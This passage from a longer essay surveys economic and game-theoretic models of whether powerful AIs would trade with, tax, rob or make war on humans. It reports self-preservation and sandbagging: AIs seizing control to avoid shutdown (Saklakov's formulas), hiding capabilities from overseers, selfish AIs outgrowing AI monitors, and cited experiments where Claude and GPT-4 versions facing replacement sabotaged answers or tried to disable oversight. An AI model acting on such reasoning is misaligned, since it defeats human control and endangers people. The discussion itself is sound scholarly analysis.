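These cases are too few and too different to prove a rule, but simple arithmetic shows why the conditions matter. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, and its neighbour gains 10 a year by trading with it. If the neighbour invades, output falls to 70. The neighbour takes half, which is 35, and spends 10 on keeping control. That leaves it with 25, more than it gained from trade, even though total output has fallen by 30. But if the most productive people flee or stop trying, and output falls to 30, the neighbour takes 15 and has only 5 left after spending 10 on control, which is less than it gained from trade.

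Silver mines and sugar plantations are close to the first case. An overseer can see how much cane someone has cut, and nobody can move a mine out of a conqueror's reach. Software companies and research laboratories are closer to the second. Their value comes mostly from what people know and are willing to use, and a guard can't easily tell whether an engineer is thinking hard. The World Bank estimated in 2018 that human capital, the future earnings people can expect from their work, made up 64 percent of the world's wealth and natural resources 9 percent.

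Production has also spread across borders. Stephen Brooks argues in *Producing Security* (2005) that this has reduced the gains from conquering an advanced country, since a factory may be worth little without designs, parts and customers from elsewhere. A country that wants its neighbour's ideas can often buy or copy them for much less than an invasion would cost.

But force can still obtain some kinds of knowledge. In October 1946, Soviet troops put more than two thousand German specialists and their families on trains to the Soviet Union, where the specialists worked on rockets, aircraft and other technology. Liberman's evidence also gives reason to doubt that complex economies are safe, because people who depend on wages, rations and railways are vulnerable to whoever controls them. His cases end with the Cold War, and no one has since tried to live off a large conquered economy built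 mainly on software and research.

The growth of knowledge-based wealth therefore protects people mainly from attackers who need their skills. An attacker that already had those skills could still profit by seizing land, energy and machines, much as earlier conquerors did by seizing silver.

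## Models in which a powerful AI prefers trade to theft

Whether an AI would gain by robbing people depends partly on what it would need from them afterwards. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines this question with a model. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, imagines a superintelligence that wants to make paperclips and cares nothing for human welfare. It needs zinc, which humans own, so it can either buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. He starts with humans who can still punish the AI, then removes their defences one at a time to see when it would take everything.

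### An AI that humans can punish

The AI moves first. It gets *E* if it buys the zinc, and *S* if it steals it and nobody responds. *S* is larger, because the AI pays nothing for what it steals. But humans can take the zinc back and fine the AI, cut its electricity or disconnect it from the internet, which leaves it with a loss of *P*. Since *S* > *E* > −*P*, the AI steals if it expects no response and trades if it expects one.

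Humans will punish a theft only if they would lose more by ignoring it. Suppose they lose 10 from a theft. If they would lose 4 by punishing the AI, they will punish it, and an AI that foresees this buys its zinc. If they would lose 15, they put up with the theft, and the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some ordinary crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

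This game has only one round, which probably makes humans look weaker than they are. A government that expects to deal with many AIs, or with the same one for years, has a reason to punish one theft to deter the next, even if the punishment itself does the government more harm than good. But that harm presumably grows with the AI's power, so deterrence is weakest against the AIs people fear most.

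### Theft in moderation

In the rest of Thompson's cases, the AI is too strong for anyone to punish. Suppose several equally strong AIs each dominate a territory, and humans can move some of their production between territories. If the local AI takes everything, people leave for good. It can avoid this by "skimming", or taking little enough that they stay.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the year it steals everything, *s* what it gets in each later year, and *T* what it gets every year by skimming. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s*. Let δ be the AI's discount factor, the value it places today on one unit that it will receive next year. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

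*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*). If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing only 28.

The threat to leave works only if the rival AI would take less. Thompson suggests that it might want less zinc or be more benevolent, but the AIs might also agree not to compete. Humans would then in effect have a single ruler and nowhere else to go.

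For that case, Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in what its people produce. If the AI takes everything this year, people have less reason to produce anything next year, so a patient AI taxes them instead. The formula is the same as before. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might even commit to a fixed tax rate, as some human rulers have done to encourage investment.

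The AI never pays for its zinc in either case, since *E* is even smaller than *s*. These AIs prefer moderate theft to total theft, but moderate theft could still be harsh, because the tax only has to leave people with a reason to keep working. French people kept working in 1943 while Germany took more than half of their country's output. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, but argues that a patient slave-owner would still feed, heal and educate its slaves if this increased what it could extract from them over time.

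An AI that can take whatever it likes from everyone has already taken over the world in the sense that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Thompson's single ruler is therefore relevant to whether humans would survive a takeover rather than whether an AI would attempt one.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has no lasting stake in human output. It has only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same people. To show why it still might not take everything, Thompson adapts a model by the economist Peter Leeson, who studied trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

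1. Humans decide how much to produce. If they make a large surplus, the AI steals it.
2. Knowing this, they make only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing.
3. They offer to produce more for an AI that pays in advance.
4. The AI either pays and waits for delivery or ignores them and gets its zinc elsewhere.

The AI discounts the future, so a later trade worth *E* is worth only β*E* now, where β is less than 1. If ignoring humans is worth *I*, the AI pays in advance when β is at least *I*/*E*. If *E* is 8 and *I* is 6, β must be at least 0.75. A less patient AI leaves humans alone, and they live at subsistence.

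If the AI does pay, humans get their best payoff, better than anything they get from the skimming or taxing AIs. This is surprising, because they have less protection here, and it depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that humans always deliver what they promise. In the model, they receive the same benefit whether or not they do the work, and they lose whatever the AI can seize if they don't. But if doing the work were worse for them than losing what the AI could seize, they would keep the payment and not work, and an AI that foresaw this would not pay.

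The other assumption is that the AI can't force people to produce. Spain obtained silver that was still in the ground by conscripting men to mine it. An AI patient enough to wait for people to produce goods it had paid for could also wait for them to produce goods under threat. Thompson discusses forced labour only for an AI with a lasting stake in its workers, but an AI without one might have less reason to treat them well.

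### What the worst outcome requires

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He also warns that building AIs that care only about the near future, as some safety researchers propose, could backfire, because such an AI would have no reason to leave anything for later.

Being able to leave protects people less than this list suggests. When there are rival AIs, a short-sighted AI still takes everything once, and its victims move only afterwards. People could recover from losing a year's zinc and then move, but they couldn't if the attack killed them.

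The results also depend on humans producing something the AI wants. Thompson justifies this with comparative advantage, the principle that you can benefit from leaving a task to someone who is worse at it if your own time has more valuable uses. A superintelligence might be better than humans at mining zinc but have more important things to do, such as designing machines for space travel.

In the formula, this assumption keeps *s* below *T*, since robbing people reduces what the AI can get later. But if the AI can run the mines with its own robots, so that *s* is 7 instead of 2, seizing the mines gives it 10 this year and 7 in every later year, while taxing gives it 6 every year. The AI would then prefer to seize the mines, however patient it is.

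Thompson thinks a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. He thinks it might still do great damage as a side effect, for example through pollution, though humans might be able to pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could offer if the AI wanted nothing they had. And even a self-sufficient AI might want the land under human cities.

### Why the law could set humans and AIs against each other

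Salib and Goldstein consider an earlier stage, when humans and AIs could still hurt each other badly. Their proposal to give AIs legal rights is meant for AIs of moderate power, which humans can't reliably control but which would face real risks and losses in a war. It would not protect humans from an AI that needed nothing from them and could defeat them at little risk. If the first AIs that people consider for legal rights are that strong, Salib and Goldstein write, humans are dead whether or not they grant those rights.

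Under present law, the company that owns an AI may delete it, retrain it or make it work all the time. The company also owns the AI's time and money, so the AI can't use either to pursue its own goals. A company that replaces a misaligned AI bears only part of the risk that the AI will fight back. Police and perhaps soldiers would side with the owner, so to be safe, an AI would have to disable far more people than the company's staff.

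Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, in which a human "attack" includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The numbers are invented, but their order reflects the assumptions that a winner can use what the loser would have used, that striking first is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

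They reject two simpler legal remedies. Threatening to punish the AI for violence won't deter it, because it already expects its owner to delete it. Giving it a right not to be deleted might help, but only by transferring value from humans to the AI. In their example, an AI that obeys while humans exploit it would get 1,500 instead of 0, and humans would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting. But if humans stopped exploiting the AI, its best move would be to attack them.

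This arrangement is also fragile. If a successful surprise attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough for both sides, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to be willing to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Humans could also withdraw the right later, and the AI would know this.

Contracts create value instead of transferring it. A contract not to go to war would be useless, since no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, such as trading a vaccine design for computing time. The AI would also need the right to own property, so it could keep its earnings, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it.

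In Salib and Goldstein's example, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have got from a surprise attack.

### Whether small trades add up to peace

That calculation counts past trades when it should count future ones. In Salib and Goldstein's model, a side that attacks ends up with a total of 5,000 no matter how many trades it has already made, as if it had to give back its earlier gains. A real AI would keep those gains, so after 1,667 trades it would compare the value of an attack with the value of the trades still to come.

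Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting because, they argue, it would in general only increase the number of trades required. But discounting also limits the total value of an endless series of trades. If the AI values each trade at 99.9 percent of the one before, all future trades together are worth only 3,000. For the total to reach 5,000, that figure has to be above 99.94 percent.

Frequent trade could solve this problem. An AI that made a million deals a day would hardly discount the next deal relative to the current one. Its choice would then depend on how much trade is worth per year compared with what it could seize. If the AI discounts the future at 5 percent a year and an attack would bring it 5,000, trade has to be worth about 250 a year indefinitely to match that. This may be realistic for an AI that would lose a lot in a war, but less so for one that could seize the world's factories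 intact.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side wants to attack if it expects the other to. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001 to the AI, it should keep the peace only when it thinks the chance of a human attack is below about 0.1 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, it can accept a risk of up to 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could exploit a weak AI, so giving up that gain to trade with it would be a believable sign that they meant to keep the peace.

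A more serious worry is that an AI with these rights could spend its earnings on computers, weapons and political influence until it could win a war easily. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the war. They would also attach duties to the rights. An AI could not buy weapons, could improve itself only under human oversight, and would have to report how it used its computing power. They oppose giving AIs a general right to privacy or a right to copy themselves freely. They suggest that humans build defences, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked.

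Their reply depends heavily on the claim that war is almost certain without the rights. If that is true and humans would lose half the time, their chance of defeat without the rights is about 50 percent, so even a 40 percent chance of a later war they were sure to lose would be an improvement. But if the chance of war without the rights is only 20 percent, their chance of defeat is 10 percent, and a 40 percent chance would be four times as high.

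Peace also depends on the AI continuing to gain from human work. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI short of computer chips might hire people to maintain its servers, because people don't need those chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

### Bargaining with an unfamiliar opponent

Salib and Goldstein's model assumes that humans and AIs both know what they would gain from war and from peace. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein doubts that they would know this. The paper also concerns AIs with roughly human-level power and sets aside those that could easily crush humanity. Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model of war between states and argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be unusually severe between humans and AIs.

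In Fearon's example, two sides that were each certain of victory could not agree on a division. Much milder overconfidence can have the same effect. If a war would destroy a fifth of the resources in dispute and each side thinks it has a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects to get 52 percent of the original total by fighting, and no division can give both sides that much.

Goldstein gives many reasons why the odds in a war between humans and an AI would be hard to judge. Nobody has ever fought one. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is little help in predicting whether it would win, and even its developers can't easily tell how it plans to reach its goals. Biological weapons might not harm it at all, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks.

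These difficulties would not cause a war if both sides reached the same estimate. Goldstein expects disagreement because humans and AIs may analyse evidence very differently. Many people may also refuse to believe that software could rebel successfully, and so assume they are certain to win. Both sides would have reasons to bluff, and bluffing works better when nobody knows the truth.

Humans can run copies of an AI through thousands of tests, a source of information that generals lack. But an AI might deliberately do badly on them. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 faced replacement by systems with different goals. Some introduced subtle mistakes into their answers or tried to disable their oversight mechanisms.

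Goldstein also expects a commitment problem, because AIs are likely to keep getting stronger as developers use more data and computing power, and may speed up their own improvement. Humans would then be like a declining state, and either side might strike first. Gradual change gives the two sides time to adjust their bargain, but AI abilities sometimes appear suddenly. However, his main evidence for sudden jumps is a 2022 study of test scores, which he has already argued are a poor guide to military strength.

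Some obvious compromises would change the balance of power. Letting an AI improve itself would make it stronger, and giving it an off switch would make it weaker.

Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights avoid the problem of shifting power because trade makes both sides richer. Trade helps because it increases what both would lose in a war, but it does not stop a much stronger AI from later demanding nearly all of the larger total. Humans who expect this may still prefer to fight early.

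If a war began, it might also be harder to contain. Human enemies have often limited their wars without a formal agreement, for example by stopping at a coastline or not using nuclear weapons. This works because each side recognises the same boundary and expects the other to respect it. Goldstein points out that AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, so they would share few such boundaries with humans.

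Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow and designing AIs that analyse information as humans do. He also suggests giving AIs their own territory or a role in democratic politics. But territory and votes are forms of power, so granting them could cause the shift in power that makes bargains hard to keep. He makes a good case that several known causes of war would be present, but he does not estimate how likely war is, and most conflicts between states with similar problems have ended without war.

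### When a patient AI attacks

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI would do better to seize control than to go on working under humans who might switch it off. The AI earns a reward of 1 in each period. If it cooperates, there is a fixed chance *p* in each period that humans shut it down for good. If it takes over, it pays a one-time cost *C* and misses one period's reward, but nobody can ever shut it down again. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating is worth

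1 / (1 − γ(1 − *p*)),

and taking over is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − *C*.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1 percent chance of shutdown, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − *C*. The AI therefore attacks if the cost *C* is below 48.75 periods of reward. The table applies the same formulas to other values.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Highest cost at which the AI attacks |
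|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | never attacks |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | never attacks |

A patient AI gives more weight to the future, which makes it more dangerous in Saklakov's model but gentler in Thompson's. This is because taking over makes the AI's future safer in the first model, while stealing everything makes its future poorer in the second. The models also describe different stages, since Thompson's ruler already holds power and nobody can switch it off. The same patient AI might seize power to protect its future, then tax its subjects lightly because taking everything would leave it poorer later.

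Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If failure would leave the AI with nothing, the AI in the top row would need about a 51 percent chance of success to attack, even if the attempt itself did not reduce its reward. If the attempt reduced its reward by 20, it would need about a 71 percent chance. The model also leaves out any benefit from working with humans. If cooperation nearly doubled the AI's reward in each period, a takeover would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed and the attempt did not reduce the AI's reward.

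Saklakov then lets humans respond. He argues that no stable peace is possible if the AI would gain from a takeover or even break even, because humans will foresee the danger and try to shut the AI down first. He concludes that peace requires an AI that would lose by taking over, either because its values make it unwilling to harm humans or because outside controls would make its losses from an attack exceed its gains.

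But he holds the chance of shutdown fixed even when humans have decided to trust the AI. If trusting it means never switching it off, that chance is zero, and the AI has no reason to attack even if its goals are very different from human ones (third row). So the model allows for peace with a misaligned AI if humans can convince it they will never shut it down.

That peace would be precarious because the model also assumes that a takeover wouldn't increase the AI's reward. If seizing human resources raised that reward by slightly more than 1 percent, the AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would gain from a free takeover even if it had nothing to fear from humans. Humans would then have given up their off switch without securing peace.

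## What happens when humans have little that the AI needs

Most of the reasons for peace in these models assume humans can still help or harm the AI. Thompson's patient ruler spares its subjects because it wants what they produce, and the small trades that Salib and Goldstein hope for require both sides to have something to sell. These reasons weaken if machines learn to do everything people do.

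The philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) examines what happens when humans have little that the AI needs in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Other models of bargaining between humans and AIs mostly compare peace with war, but Mohseni compares peace with the world before AI.

### What humans had and what they can insist on

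Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if the talks failed. That can be much less than it had before the other side arrived. Suppose a village lives on 100 a year until a strong neighbour arrives who could destroy half of what it has. The village will now accept any deal that leaves it more than 50. If it settles for 55, nothing is destroyed and both sides prefer the deal to a fight, but the village is still far poorer than if the two had never met.

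Mohseni's model starts with one unit of resources, of which humans get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is

1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>,

which rises with *x*, but more and more slowly. The number *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive, *s* is 4, and a quarter of the resources gives humans the same 0.63. In general they need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as before.

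The AI produces *κ* for each unit of resources it holds, as long as humans get enough to keep up the work it relies on. If they get less, its output falls to a fraction *θ* of that level. So *θ* measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them.

Suppose the AI cares nothing for humans, and a quarter of the resources is also enough to sustain their work. If it leaves them a quarter, it produces ¾*κ*. If it takes everything and works alone, it produces *θκ*. It will leave them a quarter only if *θ* is below ¾. The choice doesn't depend on *κ*, which appears on both sides, so a highly capable AI that still needs people to run its power stations has as much reason to leave them a quarter as a less capable one.

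The table keeps *s* at 4 and assumes that 5 percent of resources is enough to sustain human work.

| AI's output without humans, as a share of full output | Largest share it would leave them | Human payoff at that share (before AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 150 |
| 50% | 50% | 137 |
| 75% | 25% | 100 |
| 90% | 10% | 52 |

These are the most the AI would concede, and a good bargainer would concede less. If the AI has all the bargaining power and failed talks would leave humans with half their earlier payoff, it needs to offer them only about 9.5 percent of the resources. That leaves them half as well off as before, even if the AI could produce nothing without them. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameter values for an AI with no concern for humans. In 62 percent of them, some deal would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, but the predicted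 bargain did so in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not forecasts.

Rival AIs bidding for human work would push the human share up, though never past the limit in the table. Competition among humans pushes it down, because an AI that can buy the same work from several groups will pay each group no more than that group would get without a deal. Mohseni gives an example in which 5 percent of people control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. Those people stay better off than before until the AI is 92 percent independent. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them long before that, though this result depends on his assumption that they bargain from a weaker position and would lose more in a conflict.

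Humans also have leverage if they can do damage. Let *γ* be the output the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. An indifferent AI will leave humans better off than before only if

1/*s* < 1 − *θ* + *γ*.

If *s* is 4 and the AI needs nobody, peace would require humans to be able to destroy more than a quarter of everything the AI could produce. The more it can produce, the smaller the fraction a given act of sabotage destroys. Mohseni doesn't call this kind of peace mutualism, since the AI would be better off if humans didn't exist.

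The model counts some resources twice, because when bargaining fails it gives the AI the payoff of an agent that holds everything, even if humans have kept half of what they had. The simplest fix is to include whatever humans could keep in *γ*, since the AI loses the use of it. The result then means that an AI that needs nothing from humans will let them keep roughly what they could have defended anyway.

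### How much the AI would have to care

Once humans have no leverage, they can stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. Mohseni measures this by *α*, the weight the AI gives to the human payoff; the rest goes to its own output. The table shows the *α* a fully independent AI would need to keep humans as well off as before, again with *s* at 4.

| AI's output per unit of resources (*κ*) | Minimum under any form of bargaining | Needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
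|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

An AI that leaves humans their quarter gives up *κ*/4 of output. What humans gain stays the same as *κ* grows, so the AI has to value humans more and more for this to be worthwhile. The exact percentages mean little because they depend on the units used to measure each side's payoff. The trend towards 100 percent holds in any units, but only if the AI has what Mohseni calls insatiable goals: as it gets more capable, one more unit of resources must become ever more valuable to it relative to the unit's value to humans. An AI whose goals could be satisfied would need to care about humans much less to leave them their quarter.

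If humans valued the power to correct the AI as well as their standard of living, the AI would still need to care about them somewhat. An AI whose wants can be satisfied may not mind feeding everyone, but it has a reason to object to being changed. The more effective the correction is, the more the AI has to care about humans to accept it.

Humans might foresee this and stop AI development while they still can. In Mohseni's two-period version, they stop whenever they expect the later bargain to be worse for them than the present one, even if continuing could have made both sides better off. This is the commitment problem again, since the AI can't bind its stronger future self. A moderately caring AI can make the problem worse, because it gives humans a better present bargain and so more to lose by continuing. In one example, humans wastefully halt development in 65 percent of cases when the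 AI cares nothing for them and in 86 percent when *α* is 0.8. The waste disappears only when *α* reaches about 0.995. A highly capable AI that expects humans to halt it also has a reason to hide its capabilities, whether or not it is aligned.

Even well-aligned AIs may not last. Suppose that some AIs leave a quarter of their resources to humans while others keep everything, and that each kind spreads in proportion to what it keeps. The selfish kind takes over unless punishment takes more than a quarter of its resources on average. If monitors catch 40 percent of selfish AIs and confiscate half of their resources, the average penalty is 20 percent, and the selfish kind still takes over. If they catch 80 percent, the penalty is 40 percent, and the selfish kind dies out. But if the monitors are themselves AIs drawn from the same population, they catch fewer selfish AIs as selfishness spreads.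 In this example, once more than 37.5 percent of AIs are selfish, the rest can no longer stop them.

This part of the argument assumes that AIs multiply by keeping resources, but today developers decide which models to copy and which to retire, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. Mohseni counts that as a kind of punishment, so he has shown how strict the developers must be, but not that they will fail.

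He also assumes, without proof, that as AIs become more capable they will become more independent and bargain harder, and that the harm humans can do them will shrink in proportion. The first assumption matters most, because if new jobs that only people can do keep appearing, the AI may never become independent enough to reach the bad end of the first table.

His answer to Hanson, who would rely on law, is that somebody has to enforce the law after humans have lost their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, the outcome depends on whether that AI cares about humans. That seems right, though an AI might also enforce property law to protect itself from other AIs, and humans could benefit even if no AI cared about them.

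### Horses, wild animals and ants

Working horses are the standard example of a partner that stopped being useful. The economic historian Gregory Clark reports that Britain had 3.25 million of them in 1901, ploughing fields and pulling carts. By 1924, after the internal combustion engine had spread, there were fewer than two million. Clark observes that the horses, which were as good at their work as before, could always have stayed employed at some wage, but that wage would no longer have paid for their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States also fell by more than half once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

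Horses had no property, however, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. Humans now own nearly everything. The comparison fits the many people who have only their labour to sell, but not those who own land or shares.

In a similar case from biology, mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of most complex organisms, have survived in partnership with their hosts for over a billion years. But *Monocercomonoides*, a group of single-celled organisms, lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do an essential job they had done. Mohseni argues that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger side still needs the weaker or because, as with people and cattle, it controls the weaker side's reproduction, neither of which is what optimists hope for.

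Most wild animals never had a partnership with humans to lose. People who clear a forest for houses usually have nothing against the animals living there, but protecting them would cost money. Barnett discussed this comparison in the comments on his post *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) and gave three reasons to expect humans to fare better. Humans can negotiate, plan and organise, which makes them easier to accommodate. AIs that expect to become obsolete may want a rule against harming the less capable. And people may be able to upgrade themselves, for example by copying their minds into computers. The ability to negotiate makes a deal possible but doesn't guarantee generous terms. Upgrading would help most, but only those who could do it in time.

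Katja Grace (2023) responds to the objection that people don't trade with ants. She thinks ants could do useful work for us, but we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase pests off crops or report smoke inside a wall, and nobody can force them to do it. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She guesses that for $5 a day it could keep the floor of a small cafeteria free of crumbs, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Even a deal in which the ants left the house in return for honey in the garden would benefit both sides.

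An AI could talk to humans, so the communication barrier that prevents people from trading with ants would not apply. But Grace's argument also depends on ants being able to do things that people can't, and she accepts that humans may at some point have no such advantage over AIs. Humans could still offer to get out of the way, but that would be worth no more to an AI than the effort and resources it would need to move them.

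### Gains from trade without a living wage

Economists often reply that comparative advantage leaves everyone with something to sell. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 100 repairs in a day, while a person can produce one design or ten repairs. The AI gives up one design for each repair it does, but the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If the person does ten repairs for the AI in exchange for half a design each, they get five designs instead of the one they could have made. The AI hands over five designs but has time to make ten more, so both gain even though the AI is better at both tasks.

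But the AI will never pay more than one design for a repair, because it could do the job itself at that price. So the person can't earn more than ten designs a day. Suppose the land needed to feed one person would earn twelve designs a day as a site for computers. The person's wage won't cover the rent, and they starve, even though every trade they make benefits both sides. Trade leaves the person better off than they would be without it, but not necessarily better off than they were before computers started bidding for farmland.

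The columnist Noah Smith has argued that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. As Mohseni notes, Smith makes an exception for a world in which energy can be turned into computing power, where starving humans to make more AI might be advantageous.

A reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein replied that a key question was whether humans would keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. Humans would almost certainly keep a comparative advantage in something, so the important question is whether that work would pay enough to live on.

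Comparative advantage also takes both traders as given. It explains how the AI could best divide the work with existing people, but not whether the AI would benefit from keeping them. If clearing the land and building machines that do repairs better took fewer resources than keeping them, the AI could get rid of the people and trade with the machines.

The result is different if the person in the example owns the land. They can rent it to the AI for 12 designs a day and live on that income without working. Hanson and Barnett have this kind of comfortable retirement in mind, and the economics are sound. But the income depends on legal title to the land, and an AI can seize land far more easily than it can seize somebody's willingness to work.

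### How small a share would be enough

Barnett's argument that an AI would gain little by defeating weak humans also applies if humans become economically irrelevant. In the discussion of *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he compared such humans to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of anyone's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with them would have a reason to fight them.

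That is a good argument about humans as opponents, but it is weaker when humans own something the AI wants. Suppose people hold land worth 5 to an AI. While they are strong, the AI would lose 10 fighting for the land, so it leaves them alone. Once they are weak, it would lose only 1, and the land is still worth 5. People stay safe only if the value of what they hold falls at least as fast as their ability to defend it. Hunter-gatherers lost much of their land and have survived mostly in places that few others wanted.

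One commenter objected that a negotiated peace might be extortion. As humans grew weaker, the AIs would offer worse terms, until they offered humans only a painless death in return for not resisting. Both sides would still prefer that to a fight. Barnett answered that such deals would not leave humans worse off than if AIs had never existed, because the economy is positive-sum, though he admitted that he hadn't fully defended this. It needs a defence because in the last row of the first table, from Mohseni's model, resources in human hands become four times as productive, yet people end up only about half as well off as before.

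A more promising reply is that the future economy will be so large that humans would need only a very small share of it. Mohseni lists Yudkowsky among several writers who had already argued against this informally. Yudkowsky used the example of an AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar panels. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the AI could spare Earth by leaving a tiny gap. But an AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to leave the gap, because it would get slightly more energy by closing it.

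Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough for the AI to treat them kindly depends on what else it wants. An AI that values every paperclip equally would give up the same number of paperclips by being kind however large its empire was, so having more resources wouldn't reduce the concern it needed. In Mohseni's formula, if *κ* and *s* both grow tenfold, from 10 and 4 to 100 and 40, the care required of an AI with all the bargaining power stays at 87.2 percent. An AI with logarithmic utility, by contrast, would hardly notice the loss, so even a faint concern for humans would be enough.

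An AI with no concern for humans might still give up something to avoid a fight. *Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI that could probably take over but would rather not risk it, so it asks for 99.9 percent of the reachable universe and offers humans the rest. *Agenda* recommends accepting, while admitting that a world in which this is a fair deal has already failed catastrophically at alignment. The offer makes sense for the AI if it would lose at least 0.1 percent of the total, on average, by fighting. If it values every unit equally and fighting has no other downside, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything is just enough to justify the offer. If the chance is one in a million, humans can expect at most a millionth of the total.

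The critic to whom Barnett gave his 5 percent estimate for extinction also says that humans can't ask for more than the AI would lose by getting rid of them. The critic suspects that this amount would be much less than humans need to live on, and doubts that they could make up the difference by threatening to destroy things, even if they controlled every nuclear weapon on Earth.

To show how much land people need, the critic imagines everyone living as densely as in Bangladesh, at 1,300 people per square kilometre, and concludes that this would take over 5 percent of the world's land. That figure is about right. At that density, 8.2 billion people would need 6.3 million square kilometres, which is about 4 percent of all land, or roughly 6 percent excluding ice and desert. The UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion people would need just over 5 percent of all land. The critic treats this as room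 for housing and adds that farming now takes up about a third of all land. But Bangladesh's average density already includes its farms, which grow most of the country's rice, so 5 percent might be nearly enough to feed people as well as house them, at something like Bangladesh's standard of living.

A 0.01 percent share of Earth's land, which the critic considers far too little, would put about 550,000 people on each square kilometre, several times more than in any city today. If total resources were ten thousand times larger, the same share would equal everything humanity has now. Barnett and his critic are therefore partly talking about different dates. A small share of a solar-system economy could make everyone rich, but people have to survive until that economy exists, and an AI has the most use for their land while it is still confined to Earth.

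## Whether human history predicts how AI agents will behave

Most of the evidence for peaceful behaviour comes from humans dealing with other humans. Whether it applies to AI depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge a new one. The relevant cases are inventions such as the tractor, most of which made people richer, if AI is one more technology, but they include wars of conquest and the extinction of other species if it is a new kind of agent.

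### A technology or a new species

In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo, who writes about catastrophic risks, argued that automation has historically raised output and human welfare, and that it would take strong evidence to expect anything else from AI. Another commenter asked why he compared AI with automation rather than with groups of intelligent humans, who have often cooperated but have also often engaged in war and imperialism. Grilo answered that the share of the world's population killed in conflict had fallen slightly since 1400 despite enormous technological progress.

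Grilo (2024), in *Variance of the annual conflict and epidemic/pandemic deaths*, estimated that the death rate fell by 0.121 orders of magnitude per century between 1400 and 2000, which is about 24 percent a century, or 81 percent over the six centuries. The trend's R² was 8.45 percent, meaning that it accounts for only that share of the variation in the logarithm of the death rate, so the year alone is a poor predictor of the death rate. In Grilo's data, the death rate in the worst 5 percent of years was more than 400 times the rate in the mildest 5 percent, while the trend amounts to a fivefold fall over the whole period.

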